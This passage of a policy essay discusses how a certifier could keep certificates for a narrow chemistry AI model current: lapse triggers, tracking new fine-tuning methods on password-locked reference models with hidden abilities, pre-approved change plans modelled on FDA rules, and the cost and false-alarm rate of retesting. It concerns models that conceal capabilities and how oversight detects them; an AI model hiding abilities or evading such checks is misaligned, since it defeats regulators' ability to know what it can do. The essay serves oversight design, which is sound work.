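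The certificate should also lapse if anyone finds a reproducible success outside chemistry within the budget. If the model is hosted, the company may find one in its logs. If the weights are released, the certifier could pay a reward to anyone who privately demonstrates one to it.

Triggers from the outside world are harder, because neither the company nor its customers have done anything. The certifier could keep a small reference set of models with known hidden abilities, such as the password-locked models it uses to test its own team. When somebody publishes a new fine-tuning method or a much stronger general model appears, the team would try it on the reference set and record how much effort it takes to recover the hidden abilities.

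Suppose the old method needed $300 to recover 80 per cent of an ability and the new one needs $60. The certifier divides the conversion cost on every current certificate by five. A model whose cost falls from $5,000 to an estimated $1,000 keeps its certificate, while one whose cost falls from $1,200 to $240, below the $300 budget, has to be tested again. The estimate could be wrong, since a method may work much better or much worse on reference models than on certified ones. But the certifier learns from one experiment which of several hundred products need attention.

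ControlAI's draft would require ministers to review the reasoning behind the prescribed precautions at least every six months, without requiring every developer to test its models again. Hawley's bill would have the Energy Secretary update the plan for federal oversight every year. The EU's AI Act allows certificates for high-risk systems to last up to four or five years, depending on the category. If conversion costs halve every six months, they fall by a factor of 256 in four years, so a fixed term of that length would suit only models that are very hard to convert.

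### Changes approved in advance

A company that improves its chemistry model every month can't wait for a full test each time. American medical-device regulators had the same problem with software that its makers keep retraining. Since the end of 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application. The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

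The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider set out in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

The chemistry company's plan might allow monthly fine-tuning on new compounds, with limits on the number of examples and the compute used. After each update, the company would run a fixed set of tests outside chemistry, then give a team $300 to elicit whatever capabilities it could. If every score stayed below a threshold somewhat below L, the company could ship the update and send the results to the certifier. Otherwise it would have to apply again.

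Tests outside chemistry are necessary even if all the new data are about chemistry, because training in one subject can improve a model in others. The certifier should also choose new test tasks from time to time, or the company may end up tuning the model to the old ones.

The medical rules are less useful for changes made by other people. A device maker has little reason to fear that hospitals will retrain a tumour detector to write programs, and its plan covers only its own updates. Regulators mainly want to know whether the device still does its job safely, whereas the chemistry certificate concerns what the model can be made to do outside its job, and that can change even if nobody alters the model. A change plan can therefore replace some of the tests that follow updates, but not the checks on new methods.

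### The cost of testing again

Testing costs range from less than $36 of computing for Wei and colleagues to over $220,000 for Epoch AI's attempts at the Erdős conjectures. If a thorough test of the chemistry model costs $1 million, testing it twice a year for five years costs $10 million, not counting the time of the company's engineers. A large developer could afford that, but a small firm selling software to chemists probably could not.

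Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a narrow model and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong failure in ten tests is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A hospital might lose a useful product because of one misread result, so the certifier should confirm a failure before withdrawing a certificate unless the danger is immediate. Announcing a failure also helps people who want to convert the model, because if the weights are already public, they learn which file to download.

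Renewal could also encourage companies to release model weights, an irreversible step. If a hosted model needs a test every year but released weights need only one before publication, releasing the weights becomes cheaper. The certifier can remove most of this advantage by requiring released weights to meet the much higher conversion cost at the start.

These costs are a good argument against scheduling full tests frequently, but a much weaker one against watching for new methods, because all certificate holders can share the cost of the reference set. ControlAI's draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, and a certifier could apply the same principle to the interval between tests. The competitor's model, trained only on compounds and reactions, might go for years without a full test, while a general model trained to decline everything but chemistry would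 need one after almost any substantial improvement in elicitation.
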